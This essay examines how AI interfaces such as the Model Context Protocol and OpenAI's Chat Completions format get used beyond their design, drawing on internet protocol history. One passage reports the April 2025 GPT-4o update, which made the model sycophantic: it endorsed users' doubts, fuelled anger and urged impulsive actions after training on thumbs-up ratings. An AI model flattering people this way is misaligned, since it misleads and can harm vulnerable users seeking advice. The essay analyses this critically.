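# Designing AI standards and interfaces for uses their creators did not anticipate

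## Standards, interfaces and the people who build on them

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets separately built systems work together. An interface is the set of inputs, outputs and behaviours through which one system uses another. Designers have particular uses in mind, but when a design succeeds, other people use it for purposes, or at a scale, that the designers never considered. The internet is the best-documented case. It grew from ARPANET, an American military research network that began operating in 1969 to let research computers share resources, and it now carries shopping, television and telephone calls. Since late 2024 something similar has been happening, much faster, to the interfaces of artificial intelligence (AI): the protocols that connect AI models to other software, the rules that determine who may access what, and the training developers use to try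 to keep a model's behaviour safe. Each new use still relies on the original designers' assumptions, and people often discover an assumption only when it turns out to be false.

### Specifications and the code that follows them

A specification sets out what a conforming system must do. An implementation is a program that does it, and one specification usually has many implementations, written independently by different people. A protocol is a specification for messages. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), which compares internet protocols with newer ones for AI, defines a protocol as a standardised set of rules for formatting data and exchanging it between systems.

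An application programming interface (API) is an interface for programs. A weather service's API, for example, delivers the forecast shown on its website in a form that other programs can process. A software development kit (SDK) is a package of ready-made code that handles the tedious parts of a protocol or an API, so that a developer can call a function instead of composing messages by hand. With a good SDK, a developer can ship a working product without reading the specification.

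Specifications use capitalized words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY to show how strict each requirement is. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to outside tools and data, a program that offers tools on the user's own machine MUST NOT write anything to its output except valid protocol messages. A person SHOULD always be able to deny a request to use a tool. No one enforces either rule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that third parties who implement a protocol can deviate from it. They add that protocols succeed through soft power and the advantages of a large network. That pressure works well on message formats, because a program that garbles its output cannot communicate with other programs. It does very little for the advice about human approval, because software without a "deny" button can still exchange messages.

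A formal standard comes from a recognised body with a set procedure, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A de facto standard becomes common through adoption alone. The two kinds competed in the 1980s, when ISO and the international telephone committee developed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete family of network protocols. The European Community, the national telephone administrations, IBM and DEC all backed it. Its rival was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that ARPANET had adopted in 1983. TCP/IP had working code and a fast-growing number of university users. By the early 1990s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over TCP/IP. OSI died out as a deployed system, but some standards derived from it survived in niches, most notably the X.509 format for digital certificates, which internet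 security still depends on.

Developers are drawn to a common standard partly because it reduces the number of connectors they have to build. If every pair of application and tool needs its own connector, 20 applications and 500 tools may need as many as 10,000. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool implements the protocol once, for a total of 520 implementations. Each new adopter also makes the protocol more useful to existing users, whatever the new adopter wants it for.

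### Models, and the chain from developer to user

A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It produces sentences, computer code or any other writing by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access through an API.

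After a first, broad round of training, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on smaller, more selective sets of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples that pair harmful requests with refusals, so that the model becomes more likely to decline similar requests. Customers can also fine-tune a model where the API or published weights allow it.

A system prompt is text that an application's developer places before the user's input, such as an instruction to answer only questions about train tickets. The model processes it as more text, so it changes the probabilities of different responses, often strongly, but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction.

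A model on its own can only output text. Applications therefore define a format for output that counts as a tool call, consisting of a function's name and the values to pass to it. Software around the model recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text. An agent is a model run in a loop with such tools, so that its outputs take effect as actions. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as entities capable of autonomous perception, decision-making and action, which includes physical robots. The narrower definition is the useful one for MCP.

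Suppose a small software firm makes an assistant for letting agents. The model developer, perhaps OpenAI or Anthropic, has trained the model and sells access to it through an API. The firm is a downstream developer, meaning that it builds a product on a model, protocol or interface that others made. It writes the system prompt and connects the model to a property database and a calendar. The user, a letting agent, asks the assistant to draft an eviction notice. The model developer has never heard of this user, and the firm had expected requests about viewings and floor plans. Each party knows something that would help to judge the request. The model developer knows what the model does badly, the firm knows what the product is for, and the agent knows who the tenant is. However, the API passes on only what someone has put into the text.

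MCP adds further parties, because someone else may have written the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it a design principle that a tool's program should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other tools. This is sensible protection for the user, but it also means that a tool's developer usually cannot find out through the protocol what larger job the tool is serving.

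### One exchange through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, and sometimes data or reusable prompts. Despite the name, it may be a few hundred lines of code on the user's laptop. The client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The MCP documentation uses a weather tool as its example, and a full exchange with it runs as follows.

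1. Someone lists the desired servers in a configuration file. The host reads the file and creates one client for each server.
2. Each client asks its server what tools it has. The weather server returns a tool description: a name (`weather_current`), an account in ordinary language of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the inputs, with a required location and an optional choice of units.
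3. The host pools the descriptions from all its servers into a single list and gives the list to the model together with the conversation.
4. The user asks, say, whether to take a coat in San Francisco. The model produces a tool call with the name `weather_current`, the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial".
5. The host intercepts the call and finds the server that offers this tool. The client for that server sends the request, to which it attaches the protocol version, its own identity and a list of the features it supports.
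6. The server looks up the weather and returns the result, here as text.
7. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer or makes another call.

If the server needs something during a call, such as a confirmation, it returns a reply marked as needing input, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached.

The fourth step differs most from older interfaces. The model links a question about coats to the weather tool on the spot, from the user's words and the tool's description, without a rule written by a programmer. In *MCP-Eco*, a dataset of MCP software, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) identify this as the one way a server differs from an ordinary software project: a model chooses among its tools by reading prose, so the quality of the prose can change what an agent does.

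A server can run locally or remotely. In the local arrangement, called stdio (for "standard input and output"), the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same computer, and the two exchange lines of text through the subprocess's input and output channels. A local server typically has one client and, unless someone confines it, runs with the permissions of the user who started it. A remote server runs on somebody else's machines, receives each message as a web request to a single address, and typically serves many clients at once. The error-tracking company Sentry, for example, runs its official server on its own platform.

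Remote use has already changed the protocol. Every connection used to open with a handshake, in which client and server agreed on a version and on features, and remote servers could then keep track of the session. That is easy for a program with one client but awkward for a service that runs on many machines and has thousands of users. The version of 28 July 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of a server can handle it. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, this was among the changes developers had requested most.

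### From one company's release to common infrastructure

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI, its direct competitor, began adopting it across its products in March 2025. On 9 December 2025, by which time MCP had become the industry's de facto standard, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, among others. The specification of 28 July 2026 is still current, and the maintainers' November 2026 roadmap, on the MCP site, targets 30 March 2027 for the next.

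*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported 97 million SDK downloads a month and 10,000 active servers at the handover. By July 2026 the maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across their main SDKs. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so download counts indicate growth better than they indicate the number of developers.

Counts of MCP servers vary several-fold depending on what is counted as a server. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports 16,548 in the official registry on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August; *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports 21,643 in August. Tounoussi and colleagues, who also searched other directories, package collections and public code, found 78,302 candidate projects in June but warn that some are false positives. The largest count comes from *Automation's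 Early Footprint* (2026), for which the research arm of the AI company Cohere merged seven public directories in May and found 123,069 server listings with 696,291 tools. None of these counts includes the servers that companies write for their own systems and never publish.

Many published MCP servers do not work. Afsar drew 400 local servers at random from the registry and tried to start each of them once, without repairs or passwords. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake, while 150 failed to start and 53 required credentials. The true share of working servers is somewhat higher, since some would have started on a second try, but a registry listing is still weak evidence that a server works. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP reached some 70,000 potential servers in about 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. That comparison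 calls for the same caution, because an internet host was a computer that somebody had bought and connected, whereas an MCP server can be built in a weekend. Even so, MCP has spread quickly, which leaves designers little time to learn from early users before later ones arrive.

Local servers were still more common in July, but by late August, according to Afsar's figures, 49.7% of registered servers were remote only and 43.6% were local only. The setting in which a protocol is typically used can therefore change within 39 days, though two snapshots are not enough to establish a trend.

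### One interface for tasks nobody listed

The designer of a conventional API can write down what it is for. A payments API, for example, takes payments, issues refunds and reports balances, and a customer who wants something else has to use another product or misuse this one. A language model's main interface takes in text and returns text, with no list of operations to limit what the text can be about. MCP connects that open-ended interface to functions that take actions.

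Cohere's study found that existing lists of work tasks fit the tools poorly. Its researchers compared the tools with O*NET, an American database that breaks occupations down into task statements, and used a language model to judge whether each tool carries out the nearest listed task from start to finish. Only 2.6% did. When the researchers grouped the rest by similarity, 1,136 of the groups described work of some kind. In 693 of them, the tools did pieces of work smaller than anything the database records, and another 411 cut across several recorded tasks. Only 35 had no plausible counterpart in the database, and most of those concerned managing agents themselves. So little of the work is new, and in about three groups out of five the tools do parts of familiar jobs. For example, a function that adds a row to a spreadsheet belongs to no particular occupation, and it acquires a purpose only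 when a model calls it as part of someone's job.

Some of the tools that AI models use are as open-ended as the models themselves. *How are AI Agents used?*, an analysis of 177,436 tools by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that general-purpose tools for unconstrained settings, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Of those downloads, 95% involved tools that can act as well as read. Software development still accounts for 67% of tools and 90% of downloads, so the spread into other fields is at an early stage.

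Tools and agents are also used in combinations that no single developer put together. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* contrasts agent systems that one team designs as a whole, with parts that fit together, with a future in which agents from different companies regularly encounter one another and have to cooperate. MCP's maintainers expect and welcome unexpected uses. Nick Cooper, a core maintainer, wrote for the July 2026 release that the most interesting part would be seeing "the unexpected things people build with it".

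## What counts as an unanticipated use

The "unexpected things" that MCP's maintainers hope to see could include a use that somebody predicted but nobody prepared for, a use that the terms of service forbid, or a use that never crossed anyone's mind and does no harm. Internet engineers have had a more exact way of talking about this since 2008, when Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, asked why some protocols catch on and others do not. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the design of internet protocols, published their memo as RFC 5218. (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the series in which most internet specifications appear.)

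### Purpose and scale

Thaler and Aboba define a protocol's design space as the range of purposes its designers had in mind and the scale at which they expected people to use it. A protocol is successful if people use it within that space, and "wildly successful" if its use goes far beyond that space in purpose, scale, or both.

An unanticipated use is any use that the designers did not provide for, even if it is legal and harmless. The definition depends on what designers provided for rather than what they imagined, because few designers record everything they imagined, and a use they imagined but did not provide for runs into the same gaps as one that nobody thought of.

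The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which browsers use to fetch web pages, has spread beyond its original design in both directions on the chart. Programs now use it to call other programs. It also carries many other kinds of traffic, because firewalls, the filters at the edge of a private network, usually let web traffic through. *Protocol Design in the Real World* (Arkko, 2018) redrew the chart ten years later and added connected devices, private network links, and live audio and video.

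Use of version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), which carries packets of data between networks, went beyond what its designers anticipated only in scale. They meant it for every purpose, so no purpose could count as unanticipated. But an IPv4 address is 32 bits long, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses, and these became scarce only after the internet had grown far larger than the designers had planned for.

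The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) was used for less than it was designed to do, and also for something new. A computer uses it to find the hardware address that belongs to a given network address nearby. Its designers intended it for any kind of network and hardware, but nearly everyone used it for one pairing, IPv4 on Ethernet. Engineers later began using it to detect whether a computer had moved to another network.

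ARP also shows that "scale" can mean several things. Far more machines run it than its designers expected, but the number on any single local network, which determines how many machines each query disturbs, stayed within their plans. In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) call scale an underspecified concept for related reasons. Their account also includes changes in the population affected and problems that emerge with growth.

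Thaler and Aboba describe four ways that wild success can do harm. A design decision that suited the original purpose may be wrong for the new one. Early HTTP, for example, kept nothing confidential, which mattered much more once customers could send card numbers through web forms. A protocol may also perform badly at a scale its designers did not plan for. Programmers who run into a limit may change the protocol to get around it without understanding what else depends on the part they changed. Popularity also attracts attackers, who can exploit new uses and extensions that have been tested less than the original. In the worst case, the protocol collapses under attacks or load, which Thaler and Aboba call "death by success".

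They also identify three properties that make wild success more likely. The protocol is extensible, meaning it can carry any kind of content or people can easily add new kinds of message. It has no hard limit near the scale its designers expected, and it protects well enough against threats. HTTP did very well on the first two. Having no registration process also helped HTTP grow. Gopher, an older system for publishing documents online, had one.

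The case studies support some of these properties more than others. HTTP, IPv4 and the remote-login protocol SSH all spread widely despite inadequate protection, so security seems to matter more for surviving wild success than for reaching it. Thaler and Aboba accept that a protocol can survive its flaws if it is extensible enough for later versions to repair them. Extensibility also widens the use of a protocol that people have already adopted for other reasons, but it is not enough on its own. IPX, a commercial rival of IPv4, was just as extensible and arguably scaled further, yet it lost. Many argue that this was mainly because IPv4 had freely available code.

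### A chat model on the same chart

ChatGPT's use quickly exceeded its creators' expectations in scale. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a free research preview to gather feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), and a million people came within five days. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman later said he had expected a following, but not mainstream popularity. Willison (2025), who reprints that remark, put the number of users at 800 million three years after the launch. By then OpenAI had also added an image generator, and Fortune (2025) reported a million new sign-ups in one hour.

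The purpose axis is harder because nobody has specified which purposes a chat model is for. The useful boundary is the set of purposes that the developer trained and tested the model for, which is much smaller than the set of things a user can type. This boundary matters because the quality of a model's answer depends heavily on the subject and on the person asking. IPv4, by contrast, can be for everything, with no purpose unanticipated, because it moves a love letter and a payroll file in the same way, and the contents make almost no difference to whether it works.

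A use does not become unanticipated just because it becomes more or less common. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarises a study of ChatGPT conversations, reports that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of messages while writing fell from 36% to 24%, and that tutoring accounts for about 10%. OpenAI built ChatGPT to answer questions and draft text from the start, so these shifts are not in themselves evidence of unanticipated use.

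Personal advice is a better candidate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", that this was less common even a year earlier, and that it had not been a primary focus for the company. Relationships and personal reflection make up only 1.9% of messages, compared with 4.2% for programming, according to United Nations University. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 47 million. A purpose too rare to worry the designers of a research preview can come to account for millions of messages through scale alone, so the two axes are less independent than they appear in the chart.

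### Foresight, permission and assumptions

People who call a use unanticipated often conflate three questions: whether the designers foresaw it, whether they or anyone else with the authority permitted it, and whether the design assumptions still hold. Design assumptions are the conditions that the designers took for granted and that correct or safe operation depends on. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, so eight combinations of answers are possible.

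| Foreseen? | Permitted? | Assumptions hold? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fetching a public web page over HTTP |
| Yes | Yes | No | Protecting a Wi-Fi network with WEP, its first encryption scheme |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lending a friend the password to a video-streaming account |
| Yes | No | No | Cheating in an online game whose server trusts the players' machines |
| No | Yes | Yes | Using ARP to check whether a laptop has changed networks |
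| No | Yes | No | Asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in late April 2025 |
| No | No | Yes | Building a shop's price-checking kiosk on browser code licensed for academic use |
| No | No | No | Whistling into a telephone to get free long-distance calls |

A design's assumptions can fail even in its intended use, so a security failure does not prove that someone was using the design in a new way. People used WEP to encrypt Wi-Fi traffic, as its designers intended, but it protected them poorly because the designers had applied the underlying cipher wrongly.

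The Address Resolution Protocol (ARP) has a use that its designers had not planned for in 1982. A laptop that wakes from sleep can send an ARP query to the router it used last. If the same router answers, the laptop is still on the same network and can keep its old settings. This use breaks nothing because the query and the answer keep their original meanings.

Streaming companies knew that customers would share their passwords, and their terms forbade it. So many people did it anyway that Netflix began charging for it across much of the world in 2023. The video still plays normally for the friend, and the company loses only revenue. Cheating in games is also forbidden and easy to foresee, but it breaks the design's technical assumptions too. Thaler and Aboba mention early multiplayer games that began well and eventually failed because their protection against cheating was too weak. A warning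 has even less force than a ban. OpenAI advised against high-stakes uses of its speech-recognition model Whisper, but hospitals adopted it for medical transcription.

The kiosk is invented, but the licence was real. The web's early browser code was at first open only to academic users. A licence that permits a short list of uses forbids all others, including harmless ones that its writers never considered. The whistlers' use of the telephone network in the 1950s and 1960s was less harmless. American telephone exchanges used a tone of 2,600 hertz to signal that a long-distance line was free, and the engineers assumed that only telephone equipment would produce it.

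The ChatGPT case was partly foreseen. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses and adjusting the weights so that highly rated responses become more probable. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main rating, which had limited sycophancy.

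The added rating relied on the assumption that a user's approval indicates a good answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within a minute whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage may click thumbs-up long before any consequences arrive, and is more likely to do so if the answer is flattering. The checks before release did not make up for this. OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users rather than, for example, lonely people looking for reassurance. A small trial measured whether users liked the model, and they did. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and had to begin withdrawing it on 28 April.

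Yet OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance. Neither had led to a test that new versions had to pass. The researchers could therefore be said to have foreseen the problem even though the release process didn't account for it, and the release process is what matters for the design space. This isn't a pure case of an unanticipated use, because flattery also spoils code reviews, and the new use made an existing kind of fault more dangerous.

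### Misuse, off-label use and function creep

Several older terms overlap with unanticipated use, but most cover only one of the three questions. A prohibited use is forbidden by a contract, licence or law, whether or not it causes harm. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make a system work against its owner or users. It need not involve any unusual operation, since spam travels through the email system just as legitimate mail does. "Misuse" is looser, since some people apply it to any departure from the instructions and others only to harmful ones. Product law in many places uses the term "foreseeable misuse", which implies that a maker can foresee a use without approving of it.

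Off-label use is the medical term for the unapproved use of an approved drug. *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes three forms: giving the drug for a different disease, in a different way (such as a solution instead of a capsule) or at a different dose. Doctors may generally prescribe drugs off-label when they judge it medically appropriate, and *Off-Label Use*, an entry in a US government HIV glossary, defines it as a legal practice. About one prescription in five is off-label, according to Harvard Health's *What “off-label” use of a drug really is*, which gives the example of blood-pressure drugs for migraine or anxiety.

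A drug use is off-label when nobody has shown the regulator that the drug is safe and effective for that purpose, even if doctors and regulators know the use well, as they often do. A downstream developer is in a similar position when using a model for a task that its maker never tested. However, the developer has no equivalent of the doctor who considers each patient, and often no label precise enough to show which uses were tested.

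"Function creep" is commonly used loosely to mean the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper on the concept. He defines it more narrowly as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The change must be one of kind, and Koops distinguishes it from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussing. Someone who uses the term is therefore both describing a change and demanding the debate that did not take place.

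In an example from an AI Now Institute essay, a company installs a system to control who may enter its grounds, and later uses it to record attendance or to detect whether workers are wearing face masks. Each step looks like a small extension of the last, but the company ends up using the system to supervise staff. The Social Security number is a much larger case. The American government introduced it to track workers' earnings, and banks came to use it to identify customers.

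*Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) defines function creep more broadly than Koops does, as the unintended use of data for another purpose, and applies the term to criminal records, which automated background checks now draw on. On that definition, function creep is more or less unanticipated use restricted to data. On Koops's definition, either can occur without the other. HTTP's spread to video calls was unanticipated, but it was not function creep because engineers discussed it openly. Designers who always planned to widen a system, and quietly did so, could be guilty of function creep even though they anticipated the new use.

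### Does success bring unanticipated use?

Radia Perlman, a designer of network protocols, quotes the engineer Charlie Kaufman near the start of *Protocol Design Folklore*, a textbook chapter available online from InformIT. Kaufman warned that people will "eventually" use a successful protocol for purposes its designer never intended, and will then complain that the designer lacked foresight. Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

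1. A successful standard has many users, and most of them arrive after the designers have settled the specification.
2. Some of those users have needs that the designers did not consider.
3. Adapting a standard that is already in place usually costs less than getting a new one adopted.
4. Neither the technology nor anyone in authority stops people from adapting it.

If all four hold, some users will take the standard outside its design space.

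The first premise is nearly true by definition, but whether the second is true depends on the standard. Hospitals and casinos need the same thing from DHCP, the protocol that assigns a computer its network address. Users' needs vary far more with HTTP or a language model.

The third premise has good support. The designer of a new protocol for use between companies has to persuade the administrators of many networks to let it through their firewalls, whereas traffic disguised as web pages already gets through. Inter-domain multicast, a method of sending one stream to many receivers across several networks, faced a similar obstacle. It was efficient, but every router between the sender and the receivers had to support it, so most of the industry chose to send each receiver a separate copy of the stream over ordinary connections.

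The fourth premise does not always hold. WEP was widely used but could not be extended, so when it proved insecure, engineers replaced it and left the rest of the Wi-Fi standard in place. The Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), an early attempt to bring the web to mobile phones, was closed in other ways. It required royalties on two patents, anyone who wanted to help maintain it had to pay a US$27,000 entrance fee, and adding a new site often required the phone company's help. Outsiders had little chance to put WAP to unexpected uses, and it also failed. Openness may encourage both success and unanticipated use, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other.

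Unsuccessful protocols are also less likely to get into the record. Thaler and Aboba define failure as a lack of mainstream implementations, deployment or use, and a protocol that nobody uses has no unanticipated uses. This doesn't affect Kaufman's remark, which is only about successes, but it weakens the stronger claim that success produces new uses. Testing that claim requires a comparison with less successful protocols, and few people write about those. New uses can also contribute to success. Web forms opened HTTP to commerce, which then helped make HTTP ubiquitous. And a technology can find new uses even when the project it came from fails. OSI failed, but engineers used its X.509 certificates, originally meant for controlling access to a directory, to secure the web.

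Kaufman's remark has its own sampling problem, because engineers tend to write up the successes that surprised them. RFC 5218 names DHCP as a successful protocol but gives it no case study. Thaler and Aboba say they included only enough case studies, eight in all, to justify their conclusions. The word "eventually" also makes the remark hard to disprove, since a protocol used only as intended for 20 years may still be put to another use later.

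When a standard is general, open and easy to adapt, and many people already have it, the four premises give good reason to expect uses outside the design space, though nobody can say how often or how soon. To estimate this, someone would have to take every protocol published in a given year, including the forgotten ones, and record how people were using each one a decade later. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before calling an average protocol a failure, and MCP has existed for about two.

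## Workarounds and how they make systems incompatible

People who use a standard outside its design space often need something the specification doesn't offer, and many of them can't wait for the next version. A workaround is an improvised method that gets a result the specification doesn't provide for. Not every unanticipated use needs one. For example, ARP could be used to check whether a laptop had changed networks with only ordinary ARP messages. A program doing exactly what the designers intended may still need a workaround for a fault in somebody else's software.

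A feature that uses an extension point, a place the specification reserves for later additions, is not a workaround. A workaround can stop being one when the maintainers write it into the specification. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. Its 2006 specification required a router to reset its connection to a neighbour after a single invalid update. Many routers did something milder, such as treating only the affected route as withdrawn. A 2015 document recorded that practice and gave precise rules for it, as Thomson and Schinazi recount in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023).

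### How a private fix spreads

Most workarounds have no such document. Suppose a group of shops and couriers share a format for booking deliveries. It has a date field and a free-text notes field, but no field for the time.

1. One shop's customers want afternoon deliveries, which the format cannot express.
2. The shop and its courier agree to put "PM" at the start of the notes. This works the same day and needs nobody else's consent.
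3. Other shops copy the trick. Some write "PM", others "afternoon" or "after 12".
4. A courier that wants business from all the shops writes software that accepts all three.
5. A new courier follows the published specification exactly, ignores the notes when scheduling, and delivers at nine in the morning. Its customers conclude that its software is broken.

"PM" in the notes is now part of the standard in practice, although the document doesn't mention it. A shop whose note begins "PM Logistics, second floor" will get an afternoon delivery even if it didn't request one.

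Everyone in this story acted sensibly, but most of the trouble fell on people who arrived later. The maintainers could easily have ended the problem at the second step by adding a time field, but at the fifth they would have to persuade every shop and courier to change software that already works.

### The robustness principle

The courier's decision to accept all three variants has a famous justification, which engineers call the robustness principle. In his 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel advised that an implementation should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it receives, because people may interpret the specification differently even though it tries to be explicit. Thomson and Schinazi accept that premise in RFC 9413, a memo published by the Internet Architecture Board. They agree that specifications are never perfect and that a protocol in use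 is far more valuable than a flawless document.

They also agree that software should survive other programs' faults and deliberate attacks. But they object to tolerating input the specification has no rule for, whether the receiver silently ignores it or guesses what the sender meant. If receivers let a fault pass, the sender's developers may never hear about it. In what they call protocol decay, the fault then spreads and later implementations have to accommodate it.

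One example comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts web traffic. A client opens a connection with a message that can include extensions, in any order, and an extension may be empty. Some widely deployed servers dropped the connection if the last extension was empty. To reach those servers, client developers made sure a non-empty extension came last. Anyone writing a new client then had to know a rule that was not in the specification.

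Thomson and Schinazi argue that a protocol's implementations tend to settle into one of two stable states. In the first, most implementations reject errors, so a faulty new one fails at once and its developer fixes it, which keeps nearly all of them compliant. In the second, most tolerate an error, so faulty new implementations work and every later one has to tolerate the error too. The second state is hard to leave because a single strict implementation among tolerant ones looks broken.

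Thomson and Schinazi call their remedy "virtuous intolerance". An implementation that receives faulty input should stop with a fatal error and, where possible, tell the party responsible what went wrong. HTTP/2, a later version of the web's protocol, includes an error code for inadequate security, and they credit this code and the related requirements with improving security in deployed systems. Strictness works only if the specification supports it and enough implementations apply it for newcomers to encounter it early. It also shuts out anyone who cannot or will not change, and if it shuts out too many people, the protocol may split.

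All of this assumes that people can update their software. Where they can't, Thomson and Schinazi accept that temporary tolerance may be necessary. They also see a case for flexible formats when people write the input by hand, as with HTML, provided the specification defines how to handle errors.

The memo's advice on new protocols seems inconsistent. It describes the principle as best suited to the early phases of a system's design, but it also says that tolerating errors in early deployments does the most lasting damage. Both can be true if the early design phase involves a dozen developers who can phone one another, and early deployment involves thousands of strangers copying the first working code. The Board's approval of the memo was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that its guidance applied in every situation. The argument also rests on cases and experience, without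 any count of how often tolerant protocols decay.

### A workaround that won

Network address translation (NAT) is probably the most successful workaround on the internet. It lets several devices share one IPv4 address. The router gives each device a private address, substitutes its own public address on outgoing packets, and keeps a table so it can pass each reply to the right device.

A household could install NAT without asking anyone, even its internet provider, and benefit immediately, which is why Thaler and Aboba treat it as a model of incremental deployment. It also created a limited security boundary as a side effect. But nobody had clearly specified what a translator should do, so each manufacturer decided which situations to handle, and the results were unpredictable. Some kinds of application stopped working. For example, when an outside computer tries to open a connection to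 a device behind the router, the router's table has no entry showing where to send the packet. Router buyers got the benefit, but application developers had to deal with many of the failures. Thaler and Aboba conclude that the industry will accept a technically poor solution when it is easy to deploy and there is no alternative.

### OpenAI's format and its imitators

Developers of AI applications have been through much the same sequence with Chat Completions, an interface OpenAI designed for its own models. A program sends a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as "system", "user" or "assistant", and receives the next message. In *LLM-Rosetta*, Ding (2026) describes it as an early de facto standard. A company that imitates it can serve applications originally written for OpenAI. For instance, Amazon's Bedrock service offers the format to customers who bring their own models (AWS,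 *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers*).

Many open-weight models are available from several hosts, which are companies that run the model on their own machines and charge for access. For *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested 18 hosts in the last quarter of 2025. On average, 12.2 of them offered a given model through an OpenAI-compatible interface, and only 3.6 through an Anthropic-compatible one.

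The imitation is closest for plain conversation. Features that arrived later vary much more, as Ding's comparison of four formats shows.

| Feature | OpenAI Chat Completions | Anthropic Messages | Google GenAI | OpenAI Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Separate list attached to a message | Block inside the message's content | Part inside the message's content | Item in its own right |
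| Reasoning text | No field | "Thinking" block | Part marked as thought | Reasoning item |
| Streamed output | Fragments of a message | Events that open, extend and close a block | Candidate answers in parts | Events for each item |

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Chat Completions had no field for this reasoning text, so developers of open models separately added their own. Qwen's models use a field named `reasoning_content` and Gemma's use `thinking`, according to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the main repository for open models. A program that moves a conversation from one to the other has to rename the field.

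Implementations of structured output, which restricts a model's answer to a set form, have also diverged. The weather tool described earlier has an optional choice of units. To define it in OpenAI's strict mode, a developer has to mark every property as required, let the optional ones be empty ("null") and forbid any extra ones. vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight models, has different rules, and its checking of automatic tool calls can depend on which parser the operator chose. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) notes that a developer who wants one tool to work on both may have to narrow its schema or keep two versions.

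Some differences are due to company policy, not mistakes. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly reports that Anthropic let developers write the opening words of a model's answer until it released the Claude 4.6 models. Google supplies probabilities for the 20 most likely next fragments of text, OpenAI supplies none for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never supplied any. An application that needs one of these features can't switch freely between providers.

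Differences in how hosts report errors are more dangerous. Some hosts in the study by Li and colleagues returned HTTP status 200, which means success, with an error message or no content. A client that checks only the status code will treat such a failure as an answer. The study rates both kinds of reply as very common but publishes no counts. Several of its authors work for a company that routes requests among hosts and gains if customers believe that hosts differ, a conflict of interest they disclose.

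Application developers have responded by accepting malformed tool calls and trying to repair them. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for engineering simulations, reports that some Qwen models wrote tool calls as ordinary text instead of putting them in the proper field. The system tries four methods in turn: it reads the whole answer as data, looks inside any code block, takes the first passage in braces, and finally closes missing brackets and searches for familiar patterns. The last method guesses what the model would have written. A wrong guess in a simulation may waste some computing time, but in other uses it could destroy data. Suppose an instruction to delete the folder `/projects/old-drafts` breaks off after `/projects`. Closing the bracket would produce a valid command to delete the whole `/projects` folder.

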